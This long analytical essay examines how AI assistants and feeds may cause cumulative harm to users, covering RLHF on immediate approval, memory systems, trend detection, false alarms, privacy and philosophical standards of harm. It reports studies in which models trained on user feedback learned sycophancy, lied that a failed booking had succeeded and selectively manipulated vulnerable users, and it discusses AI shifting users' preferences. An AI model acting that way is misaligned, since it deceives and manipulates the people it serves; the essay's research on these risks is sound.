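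The Commission concluded that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. This is the most direct official testing so far of a limit on repetition. But the Commission keeps its methods secret to stop platforms from adapting to them, so independent researchers cannot check the results. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

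By early December 2026 the Commission had not issued a final decision. If it confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual global revenue. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as how long they watch. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would forbid platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Lisa Dittmer, a researcher at Amnesty International, argues that the case will change little without binding design rules of this kind (*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, 2026).

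### Training on immediate approval

Training can give assistants the same problem as the feed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's replies, and developers train the model to produce highly rated replies more often. A second model, trained to predict people's ratings, often does most of the scoring. People rate a reply soon after reading it, before its consequences occur.

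Suppose the invented user asks at night whether an email sounded rude. A warm reassurance gets a rating of 0.9 but does 0.5 of harm later by strengthening the habit of asking. A kind reply that encourages the user to wait for the answer gets 0.6 and brings a later benefit of 0.3. The totals are 0.4 and 0.9, so the second reply is better for the user. Training on ratings counts only the 0.9 and the 0.6, so it favours the first. This amounts to setting β to zero in the earlier formula for present bias, which gives the future less weight than almost any user would.

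In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave more approval than average to potentially disempowering conversations also suggests that training on user approval can encourage harmful responses.

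In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In another, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who responded well to encouragement. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, the model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

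That result matters for cumulative harm because a check of average behaviour would mostly sample the other 98%. Mixing safety examples into the training and using another model to screen out bad replies sometimes helped, but in other cases the manipulation became subtler. The models were much weaker than current ones and the simulated users were built to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what models can learn from this kind of reward but doesn't establish how today's assistants behave.

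One proposed remedy is to collect the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant that advises people on purchases. A customer may be pleased to hear that a product has a feature they want, and find out only after paying that it doesn't. Ordinary feedback rewarded the pleasing answer. *RLHS* instead showed raters a simulation of what happened after the purchase before they gave their rating. Models trained on this hindsight feedback served people's goals better, including in a study with human participants.

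Hindsight works well here because the customer soon opens the box and sees whether the product has the feature. A user whose friends have slowly stopped calling has no such moment, and simulating the next six months would require assuming the effects that researchers haven't yet measured.

Other work rewards a reply for what it contributes to the rest of the conversation. For *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues simulated several possible continuations after each reply and scored the outcomes. A model trained this way asked more useful questions early on. In a test with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. This training discourages replies that please the user now and cause confusion five minutes later, but it accounts for effects only up to the end of the task.

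Mitchell and colleagues want developers to go further and build measures of long-term well-being into training, so that short-term engagement does not drive it. They caution that models that estimate psychological traits from a person's writing are still weak substitutes for validated questionnaires. A reward that arrives slowly is also hard to learn from. If a user gets ten replies a day and gives one rating a month, training has to divide that rating among about 300 replies, and a bad month at work would lower it whatever the assistant wrote.

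Measuring over a longer period will not help if developers measure the wrong thing. A reward for users who are still active after six months covers a longer period than a thumbs-up, but it would favour an assistant that users cannot do without. Users' ratings can also mislead, even after a long delay. In the earlier melioration example, the user would still prefer the agent to friends in hindsight, so the damage shows only if someone compares the user's evenings now with those before the habit began.

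### Where the comparison breaks down

A feed chooses the next item for someone who has not asked for anything in particular, so it can replace the tenth sad video with one about gardening and the viewer may never notice. This kind of dispersion does not work for an assistant, because a user who orders wine will notice if juice arrives. If the assistant dropped the order without saying so, or falsely claimed that the shop had run out, it would be deceiving the user. Any limit on an explicit request therefore has to be visible to the user.

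A request is also better evidence of what someone wants than a few extra seconds spent on a video, because putting it into words takes some thought and the user could have asked for something else. But people also make requests on impulse, as with the late-night takeaway. Relying on explicit signals, as the Commission prefers, would improve a feed more than a household agent, which already acts mainly on what users tell it.

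Assistants can also learn about users in ways a feed can't. Li and colleagues point out that people tell an assistant their fears and hopes, and that it can ask for more. It can then tailor its reply to that person, and may still remember the exchange a month later. Li and colleagues hypothesise that this could make the loop between a user's behaviour and the system's response tighter than on social media. An assistant trained on approval would also have more personal information to use in flattering users than any feed has.

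An assistant can use the same ability to avoid the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. Their platform observes only behaviour, so it cannot tell a long session that the user valued from one the user regretted. An assistant can explain what it has noticed and ask whether the user is happy with it. In the wine example, the user's answer might settle this, which order data alone could not do.

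## What an assistant can see, and how often it will be wrong

An assistant can ask about a pattern only after noticing it, which requires records from before the change and some way of comparing them with the present. Even then it will often be wrong, because most users whose records look worrying are fine.

### What assistants store

In a product with memory, the application saves information outside the language model and adds some of it to the prompt with the user's new message. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes three ways of saving it: a structured profile of facts about the user, summaries of past conversations, and a searchable store of the conversations themselves. The search works by meaning as well as by exact words, so a request for dinner recommendations can bring up an old note about a gluten allergy.

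A household agent may also have order histories, calendars and device logs. These are the most useful records for spotting a trend, because each entry has a date and often a quantity. How much history an assistant can see also depends on the product, the settings and the price. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) found that Claude's memory was on by default on every personal plan, but only paying users could have Claude search old chats.

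Saved facts are often interpretations. In March 2026 Google launched a tool for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini, and its demonstration showed a self-described "durable synthesis" of one person's stored memories. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, observes that such a log contains more of what a system inferred the user meant than of what the user said. A user who switches assistants this way transfers the old system's conclusions but may leave the dated records behind. The new assistant might have a note that the user enjoys wine but no record that they used to order one bottle a week.

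### Why finding facts does not reveal a trend

When a user orders four bottles of wine, a memory search might return the delivery address, the brand they like and last week's order. All of that helps the agent place the order. Nothing in the request would lead the agent to fetch the orders from three months ago and compare them with the new one.

*TransMem* (2026) identifies a similar problem with changing preferences. A user can ask for a recommendation without mentioning the event that changed their taste, so the record that best matches the question may be out of date. The paper proposes saving each change as a separate record that links the old preference to the new one. This works for a user who becomes vegetarian in May, but less well for wine orders that gradually increase over two months, because no single order marks the change.

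Some memory systems discard the evidence. *Mem++* (2026) explains that one existing system overwrites an older fact when a newer one arrives, another lets old memories fade, and others keep the older fact with its date. A system that replaces "orders one bottle a week" with "orders four bottles a week" has the current figure but no longer has the baseline needed to detect the increase.

Rules about what to save can have the same effect. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, never counts a single order or complaint as proof of anything lasting about a user, and it keeps one-off emotions and weak inferences out of long-term memory. Records of particular events are exempt from its strictest tests. It makes sense not to conclude from one bottle that someone is a wine drinker, but a system can't detect a trend unless it keeps, somewhere, the entries that mean little alone.

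In *DynamicMem*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to notice a habit than to recall it. They generated 15 months of activity for ten invented people across 16 apps, averaging 1,772 events per person. When a question named a habit and asked for its details, five memory systems scored between 52 and 57 out of 100. In another test, the prompt described only a situation, such as a Sunday morning at 9:15 with coffee just poured, and the system had to work out that the person's weekly budget review was due. The systems had the same memories in this test but scored only between 5 and 10.

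Summarising also lost information. One system correctly recalled for months that a person liked to learn from technical white papers, a preference found in a single email. By the end, accumulating records about workshops and cooking had pushed the email out. If a user says once, in January, that they want to drink less, hundreds of routine orders could push out that remark in the same way.

This benchmark used invented people and tested whether the assistant gave timely reminders, not whether it could spot a decline. The answers came from GPT-5 mini, which is well behind current models. A better model alone might not help much, because in more than 93% of the failures that Xie and colleagues examined, the memory system had not supplied clear and complete evidence. Other benchmarks are even further from the problem. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) notes that two earlier ones test changes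 to a user's information across no more than two or three sessions.

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by using ordinary software, rather than the language model, to count the bottles ordered each week and compare the count with a baseline. This also avoids language models' trouble with elapsed time.

### What the records leave out

An order log records only what a user buys through the agent. Suppose someone used to buy three bottles at the supermarket and one through the agent, and then moves all the shopping to the agent. Orders rise from one to four while drinking stays the same. The log can also hide a problem. A user who is embarrassed about the orders may go to the corner shop and buy some of the bottles there instead, and the drop in orders will look like an improvement.

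The log also doesn't show who drinks the wine, and some bottles may be presents. When several people share an account, the agent may attribute one adult's wine, another's cancelled dinners and a teenager's worries at night to a single person.

Social life is especially hard to see. The agent has a record of every dinner it helped to cancel, but none of a neighbour dropping in or a plan made with friends at work. Someone who has swapped restaurant dinners for evenings at a friend's house may cancel more often but see people just as much.

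Records also start too late. If the user was already buying four bottles a week when the agent arrived, the agent will treat four as the baseline and will not detect any rise that came before. The people with the most settled habits may therefore look the most stable.

### Detecting a rise in the wine orders

Statisticians have a standard method for detecting small, persistent changes, called a cumulative sum. It came from factory quality control, where a machine may drift out of adjustment too slowly for any one measurement to show it. The software keeps a running total S and updates it every week:

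new S = max(0, S + x − m − k)

Here x is the number of bottles ordered that week, m is the baseline and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With a baseline of 1 and an allowance of 0.5, the total S rises in any week with more than 1.5 bottles and falls in any week with fewer. It can't go below zero, so a month without wine doesn't offset a later rise in orders. The software raises an alarm when S passes a chosen level, in this case 4.

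Suppose the invented user orders one bottle a week before week 1, then 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3 and 4 bottles in weeks 1 to 7, and four a week after that. The table compares a fixed baseline with one that the software updates each week to the average of the previous four weeks.

| Week | Bottles | S with baseline fixed at 1 | Updated baseline | S with updated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
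| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 8 | 4 | 8.5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 4 | 11 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 13.5 | 3.75 | 3.25 |

The alarm sounds in week seven with the fixed baseline but never with the updated one. With the updated baseline, the total peaks at 3.5 in week nine and then falls back to zero, because by then the software treats four bottles as normal. A personalised assistant would naturally use recent behaviour to predict the next order, so a system built for convenience may come with the wrong baseline for this alarm.

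A fixed baseline causes a different problem. If a partner has moved in and four bottles a week is now normal for two people, the total will keep climbing for as long as they live together. The software could reset the baseline only when the user explains the change, rather than automatically as the weeks pass, so that an unexplained rise stays visible.

The method also needs a limit on how much a single event can count. A user who normally buys one bottle but orders six for a party reaches 4.5 in one week, which sets off the alarm. If the total can rise by at most 2 a week, the party adds only 2, and four ordinary weeks bring the total back to zero. The alarm for the invented user would still sound in week seven, at 5.5.

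When a user deletes records, the software should also leave the total unchanged until new data arrive. For example, the total is 3.5 at the end of week six, and the user deletes the next three weeks of orders. If the software treats the gap as three weeks without wine, the total drops to zero.

This detects only a change in orders, which isn't enough to show harm. A smaller allowance or a lower alarm level would detect the rise sooner, but would also flag more people whose orders had risen for a few weeks by chance.

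### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose 3% of an assistant's users have a harmful pattern. A test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pattern | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| No harmful pattern | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
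| Total | 1,210 | 8,790 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 1,210 flags are right. A flag raises the chance that a given user has the problem from 3% to about 20%, but an assistant that treated every flagged user as a problem drinker would still be wrong four times out of five. Whether a one-in-five chance is enough reason to speak depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Catching more of the real cases would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the test caught all 300, that share would be only about 24%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half the flags to be correct when the test catches 80% of the real cases, it could wrongly flag only about 2.5% of unaffected users.

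Testing a group in which the problem is more common also helps. Among users who have told the assistant that they want to drink less, perhaps 20% have a harmful pattern. In that group, 67% of the same test's flags would be correct. A remark the user made months ago can therefore improve accuracy more than a better algorithm would, provided the memory system has kept it.

The assistant could also require two separate tests to agree, each as accurate as the first. If the tests made mistakes independently, it would catch 64% of real cases and wrongly flag only 1% of the others, so about 66% of flags would be right. Often, though, the mistakes won't be independent. In the invented case, a new partner could explain both the extra wine and the cancelled dinners, so the second signal would add little evidence of harm.

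Repeated testing adds errors. If the software ran a new test every month and its mistakes were independent, 72% of unaffected users would get at least one false flag within a year. In practice the mistakes would tend to fall on the same people, such as the household that really does have a second drinker, so fewer people would get a false flag but some would get one every month. Watching more behaviours has a similar effect. With 20 behaviours and a 2% yearly chance of a false flag on each, about a third of unaffected users would get at least one.

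### How gambling operators look for harm

For years, gambling companies have searched customers' records for signs of harm. Britain's Gambling Commission requires online operators to monitor how much customers spend, how long they play and how their behaviour changes. Common warning signs include larger or more frequent deposits, higher stakes after a loss, playing through the night, and cancelling a withdrawal to gamble the money. An operator may set a threshold for each sign or train a model that combines them into one risk score.

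To train a model, the operator needs examples of customers who came to harm. Many models use self-exclusion, in which customers ask the operator to block their accounts, because the operator already records it. But many people with a gambling problem never ask for a block, and some who do are just fed up with the operator. A screening questionnaire measures harm more directly, but only some customers will fill one in.

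Researchers often measure a model's accuracy by how often it scores a randomly chosen problem gambler higher than a randomly chosen other customer. Guessing would do this half the time, and published models often do it about 80% of the time. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a model this accurate that wrongly flags 10% of other customers will catch only about 46% of problem gamblers, not 80%. About one flag in eight would be right if 3% of customers had a problem, and about one in three if 10% did. The test in the earlier example, which caught 80% and wrongly flagged 10%, was therefore better than many real ones.

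Gambling operators also have data that is easier to interpret than a household agent's. Their accounts record exactly how much a customer loses, and that loss is part of the harm. A wine order is only indirect evidence of drinking, which is only indirect evidence of harm. But an operator generally sees only its own accounts, so a customer who loses £200 there and £2,000 elsewhere may look cautious. Similarly, a user who buys most of their wine at the corner shop may look like a light drinker to the agent.

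### Reading a state of mind from messages

A companion agent has no weekly quantities to track and must rely mostly on the user's words. It could estimate loneliness or low mood from them, but Mitchell and colleagues distrust such estimates, partly because a score may not measure the trait it is named after. For example, a model that scores loneliness might learn to respond to mentions of being alone. It would then give a high score to someone enjoying a quiet weekend alone and a low score to someone who feels lonely in a crowded house. A change in writing style, such as one caused by switching to voice dictation, could also produce a trend in the score when the user's mood hasn't changed.

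Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, propose tracking the user's relationship with the chatbot instead. They divide it into five stages:

- using the chatbot as a tool
- attributing thoughts and feelings to it
- adapting to its apparent social role
- becoming emotionally attached to it in daily life
- letting it displace human relationships

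The system can't observe the stage, so it keeps a probability for each one. After every message, it updates these probabilities using its own earlier replies and cues such as the user sharing something vulnerable. It then chooses among five kinds of reply, from reinforcing companionship to steering the user towards other people. In the main tests, it allowed a reply only if some sequence of later replies would keep the estimated chance of reaching the last stage within the next eight turns at or below 5%. That had to hold under each of three models of how the user might react.

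Picano and Niyato tested this on 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns. In one main configuration, the system's best guess of the user's stage was wrong in 44.1% of turns, compared with 65.5% when it used only the current message, without the earlier conversation. The error rate was lowest, at 16.4%, when the assistant always gave the most immediately helpful reply. In that case almost every simulated user reached the last stage, which is probably the easiest to recognise. An assistant may therefore be most certain of a harmful pattern when it is too late to prevent it.

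Rough estimates were still good enough to guide replies. With the system that used history, users reached the last stage in 2.67% of conversations, compared with 67.67% under a policy meant to resemble deployed chatbots. A simple filter that looked only at the current message also achieved 2.67%, but it steered users towards other people in 27.7% of turns, compared with 18.4% for the system that used history. In this setup, the main benefit of tracking the relationship was fewer unnecessary interventions. Planning seven turns ahead instead of two cut the rate of harm to 0.17%, though the replies were somewhat less helpful.

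These simulated users followed the simulation's equations. One assumption was that users were 7.4 times as likely to move to the next stage after a reply reinforcing companionship as after a neutral one. Stronger language models might make fewer mistakes than the very small ones used to pick out cues, but real people are less orderly than simulated ones. The researchers checked the cues on 177 real messages, treating other language models' answers as correct. No one has shown that the five stages can be identified reliably from a real person's chats over several months.

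### Privacy

Each of the invented user's requests reveals little, but together they could reveal a drinking problem, a failing friendship or an anxiety disorder that the user never disclosed and may not have recognised. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity explains why inferring these things can wrong the user even if nobody outside the household learns anything. It holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that privacy depends on keeping to those norms. Someone who tells an agent to buy wine expects it to pass the order to a shop, but may not expect it to combine the order with their late-night worries to assess their health.

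The law gives people some protection over what a system infers about them. Loomba and Leong note that California's privacy law counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. Loomba and Leong describe an assistant that has a record of its user's gluten allergy. When the user asks it to find a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, it wrongly infers that the user no longer has the allergy, and the error affects later recommendations.

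A note that someone "may be drinking too much" could do more damage, and the user can correct it only if they know it exists. The note may also last a long time. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which examines how language models make up details about users, notes that deployed memory systems tend to keep old entries. If someone stopped drinking in March, their assistant could still be treating every dinner booking as a warning sign in December.

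The software can detect a trend without keeping a file of such conclusions. The cumulative sum needs only the baseline, the current total and a few settings, so the software could delete older orders and never record an opinion about the user's health. But then the user couldn't check why the alarm had sounded. Keeping weekly counts for a few months would let them see the evidence without storing their messages or moods.

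Shared homes make this harder. If an agent mentions the wine through a kitchen speaker, everyone in the room hears. If two adults share the account, asking one about the orders may expose the other's drinking. A controlling partner could use a list of cancelled plans and requests for reassurance to argue that the user is unstable or check that they are staying at home. Separate profiles and private notifications reduce these risks but do little for someone whose partner insists on seeing their phone.

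OpenAI addressed some of these questions on 29 October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The German publication KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on memory and context. Its general rule is that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misread or unsuitable for the audience. Several more specific rules bear on harmful patterns:

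- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. "You have ordered four bottles a week since March" is a record, while "you are drinking more" is an inference.
- It should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, it should state its assumption or ask. An agent that pays bills automatically, for example, should check with the user if the payee's bank details change.
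- It should answer questions about how it used context fully and accurately. That is easier with a weekly count than with a language model's overall impression of someone.
- A preference it has inferred must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. A guess that the user would rather drink less therefore doesn't entitle the agent to drop the order.

The Model Spec also adopts contextual integrity by name. In its example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The pregnancy example is easy because the colleagues have no need to know. A harder case would be a user asking the household agent to send their partner a summary of the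 month's spending. The partner helps pay for the wine and has a fair claim to see the total, but an itemised list would show every bottle.

OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use today "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

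## By whose standard a pattern counts as harm

The same six months of requests can look harmful or harmless depending on what counts as being worse off. The standard could be what the user wants now, what they have said they want over the long run, what they would approve of after thinking it over, or an outside view of health or a good life. These standards often give the same result, but they differ when a user's wishes conflict or have changed. After months of use, the assistant may have helped change those wishes.

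### What the user wants now

To apply this standard, the assistant needs to know only what the user is asking for and whether they mean it. By that standard, the wine orders and cancelled dinners in the invented case do no harm, because the user wants both.

The requests for reassurance are different. Each time, the user wants an answer, but only because they are worried, and they don't want to be worried. Going from being worried twice a week to fifteen times makes them worse off by their own present wishes, whatever caused the increase. An assistant that looked only at the requests would miss this.

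Present wishes are also a poor guide when someone is impatient, as with the late-night takeaway. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people build their preferences out of values and reasons, which can conflict with what they ask for at a given moment. Judging harm by present wishes also offers no protection if those wishes change for a bad reason.

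### What the user has said about the long run

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user called Alice who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

To judge Alice by her long-run goals, the assistant needs to know what she said, when she said it and whether she has really withdrawn it. She could use the same words whether she changed her mind because her doctor gave her good news or because it is eleven at night and she is hungry.

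Goals also change, so someone who wanted to drink less while training for a race may no longer want to once the race is over. Other people state goals that they like the sound of but never meant to pursue. Many users, including the one in the invented case, have never told the assistant what they want from the next few years, so this standard cannot determine whether their wine or their cancelled dinners count as harm.

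### Reflective endorsement

Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would give to a pattern after seeing all of it and thinking it over. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) uses the similar concept of ideal preferences, which people would have if they were fully informed and had time to deliberate.

The assistant can try to predict what the user would conclude, or show them the pattern and ask. Asking is more reliable, because with prediction a developer can pass off its own opinion as the user's better judgment. A user who learns that their wine orders have quadrupled might be shocked, or might reply that a partner has moved in.

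The user's answer will depend partly on what the assistant shows them. A list of cancelled dinners looks sad by itself, but less so beside a list of what the user did on those evenings. The user has also just lived through the six months in question, which may have changed what they value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution when people change their minds because they have learned something. But when someone's values have drifted, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so more information won't show which to follow.

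### An outside view of health or flourishing

An outside standard doesn't change with the user's wishes. For example, the UK's chief medical officers advise adults not to regularly drink more than 14 units a week. Four bottles of 13% wine contain about 39 units. If a new partner drinks half, each person still has nearly 20, so the innocent explanation reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. To apply the guideline, the assistant would need to know who drinks the wine. It would also have to ignore whatever the wine adds to their evenings, which the guideline doesn't measure.

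Flourishing is broader and harder to specify. Manzini and colleagues start from what makes relationships between people appropriate and propose four values as a minimum:

- **Benefit:** the relationship should not consistently cost the person more than it gives.
- **Flourishing:** it should leave room for the person to grow into who they want to be.
- **Autonomy:** the person should act on motives of their own, with enough information and without coercion or manipulation.
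- **Care:** those with more power should attend to the needs of those who depend on them. Here that duty falls on the developer, for instance when it withdraws a feature that people rely on.

Manzini and colleagues use "benefit" for separate, short-term effects and "flourishing" for long-term ones. Nightly reassurance can therefore benefit the user every time and still not help them flourish, if they never become able to send an email and wait for the reply without reassurance. Manzini and colleagues also worry about "frictionless" relationships, in which users get used to company that never resists them and come to expect the same from people. They add that a relationship may be good for the user and still be inappropriate if the user neglects someone who depends on them. None of the other three standards would necessarily identify that problem.

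These values are a minimum standard and don't imply that one way of life is better than another. Manzini and colleagues do not think everyone should use an assistant for self-improvement, and they warn against assistants that make decisions that conflict with a user's own idea of their well-being. They leave open whether an assistant should follow short-term wants or long-term interests, and they acknowledge that they drew the values from Western traditions. An assistant that tried to go beyond this minimum would need a theory of the good life, including, for example, how much time to spend with friends, and many users would reasonably reject that theory.

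### Three contrasting users

One user cancels as many plans as the invented user, spends the evenings reading and is happy. Another used to cook every night but now has the agent order dinner and spends that hour with a small child. A third says their drinking is fine, but last spring asked the assistant for help cutting down.

| User | Wants now | Stated long-run goals | Reflective endorsement | Outside view |
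|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers solitude | No harm | No harm | Probably no harm | Possible harm, if being alone affects their health |
| Gave up cooking | No harm | No harm | No harm | Little or none |
| Says the drinking is fine | No harm | Harm, unless they have withdrawn the goal | Unknown | Harm, if the amount is risky |

The parent has lost a habit and perhaps a skill, but no standard gives much reason for concern. Only the outside view gives reason for concern about the happy solitary user, and it relies on what is true of people on average. If isolation tends to make people ill, that is a reason to wonder whether this user is worse off, but it doesn't establish that they are.

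The drinker is the hard case. They may have cut down to a level they are content with, or reconsidered and decided that the wine is worth the risk. They may have tried to cut down, failed and stopped minding. In all three situations, they could truthfully say that the drinking is fine.

### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

The philosopher Jon Elster described one way people stop minding, using the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's account, this change is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. If someone then took the grapes away, a standard based on the fox's wishes would not count that as a loss.

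Martha Nussbaum, also a philosopher, writes about people who have learned from poverty or oppression to expect little. She argues that satisfying preferences formed this way does not make their lives go well, so they can be content even when something is wrong. Most users of a household agent are not deprived in this way, but their options can still shrink. For example, after months of cancelled plans, a user's friends stop inviting them, and the user may then decide that they never liked dinner parties.

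The order of events offers a partial test for sour grapes. The happy solitary user was turning down dinners and enjoying evenings at home while invitations were still arriving, which makes sour grapes unlikely. Someone who began to dislike dinners only after the invitations stopped looks more like a case of sour grapes. However, an anxious person also turns down invitations they could accept, so the test doesn't rule out avoidance.

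Adapting can also be sensible, as when a runner with a ruined knee comes to love swimming. Elster himself distinguished sour grapes from deliberately shaping one's own character, for example by deciding to want less and working at it. Critics of Nussbaum add that it can be disrespectful to treat what people say they want as a symptom of their circumstances.

### Transformation by small steps

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, raised a related problem in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. A transformative experience teaches people something they could not have known beforehand and changes what they care about most. Her main example is becoming a parent. In a more fanciful one, which Paul (2019) summarises, Dracula offers to make you a vampire, and your friend explains that you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one. The change may replace your present preferences,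 and you can't yet consult the new ones.

Such changes can be gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love, which transforms people over decades together rather than at the first coffee or dinner. *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many transformations build up over long periods. Months with a companion agent could in principle have this effect, although the trials described earlier did not test for change on that scale.

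The parent who gave up cooking shows why the earlier self's standard should not always prevail. Before the child was born, the parent might have been dismayed at the idea of losing their evenings in the kitchen, but they did not yet know what they would gain. Yet a drinker could likewise argue that last spring they had no idea how pleasant their evenings of drinking would become. Several critics of Paul reply that people can learn much about an experience from others who have had it. This reply is especially strong for alcohol, since so many people have described where heavy drinking led them.

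Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. A user could leave similar instructions, asking the assistant not to believe them if they later say their drinking is fine, but few requests for help are that explicit.

Richard Pettigrew proposes weighting the values of a person's past, present and future selves and combining them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that last spring's self scores the present drinking at −6 and today's self scores it at +2. If the past self has weight w and the present self has the rest, the combined score is 2 − 8w. The drinking then counts as bad whenever the past self has more than a quarter of the weight, but the calculation doesn't determine what the weight should be. Paul objects that this treats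 a person's later selves like other people, and that it assumes different selves' scores are comparable.

Another philosopher, Farbod Akhlaghi, argues that we have a duty not to interfere when people choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. This duty protects someone who decides to live alone to see what it is like. It less clearly protects a change that results from a hundred small orders, since the user may never have chosen it.

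### Which self an assistant should serve

Carroll and colleagues model this problem mathematically. AI training normally assumes that a user has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each of the AI's actions. They replace it with a set of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the user might be in, which includes the user's wishes, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change the user's state, and so change how the user scores its later actions.

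In their example, an AI system can leave a user called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob's original self scores being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. As a believer, he scores them at −100 and 100. Over ten rounds, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
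| Believing Bob | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is in each round | 100 | 800 |

**The earlier self.** Judging by original Bob's scores protects him from this influence, but the same rule can keep people in views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns even if he would later have questioned them. In another case, adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his first ambition would keep pushing him to write.

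**The later self.** People often judge better in hindsight, which is a reason to trust the later self. But an AI system can then succeed by changing the person who judges it. Alice's assistant might learn that calming her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content, but her earlier self would be horrified. Scoring each moment by the self who lives through it has the same flaw, though it seems fairer. The bottom row of the table favours converting Bob, even with only three rounds.

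**The self without the assistant.** One could instead use the preferences the user would have developed if the assistant had never existed, though nobody can observe them. This excludes all of the assistant's influence, including good influence such as help that gave a shy user the confidence to go to dinners. The user might also have started drinking more without the assistant, in which case these preferences would be no wiser than the user's real ones.

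Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be much use. Their most careful proposal allows an AI system to act only in ways that every possible self would find at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the only option it allows is doing nothing. In the drinker's case, even a weekly count of bottles might fail the test, because the drinker's self from last spring would welcome it and the present self might resent it.

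They also give an example with the same numbers as Bob's, but one where most people's sympathies would probably be reversed. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Any rule based only on the scores must treat Bob and Diana alike. To tell them apart, someone has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate, and people disagree about that.

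These toy examples are built to show that each rule can fail, not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI system knows every self's preferences, which makes its task easier than in real life. But their model has no direct way to express users' wishes about how their own wishes should change, which could help the system. Alice's first instruction was such a wish, since it concerned requests she had not yet made.

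### Norms that come with a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. They propose that it meet the standards appropriate to its role, as people do in theirs. A shop that delivers four bottles of wine has no duty to ask about them. An old friend might mention them, and a doctor the customer had asked for help with drinking certainly should. None of them has to decide which of the customer's conflicting preferences is the real one.

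For a general assistant, they suggest starting from the ideal of a good assistant. This assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that a preference in one part of life carries over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without deciding for them. It recognises that the person's values can take priority over an immediate request. It lets those values change, even by drift, but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people's interests.

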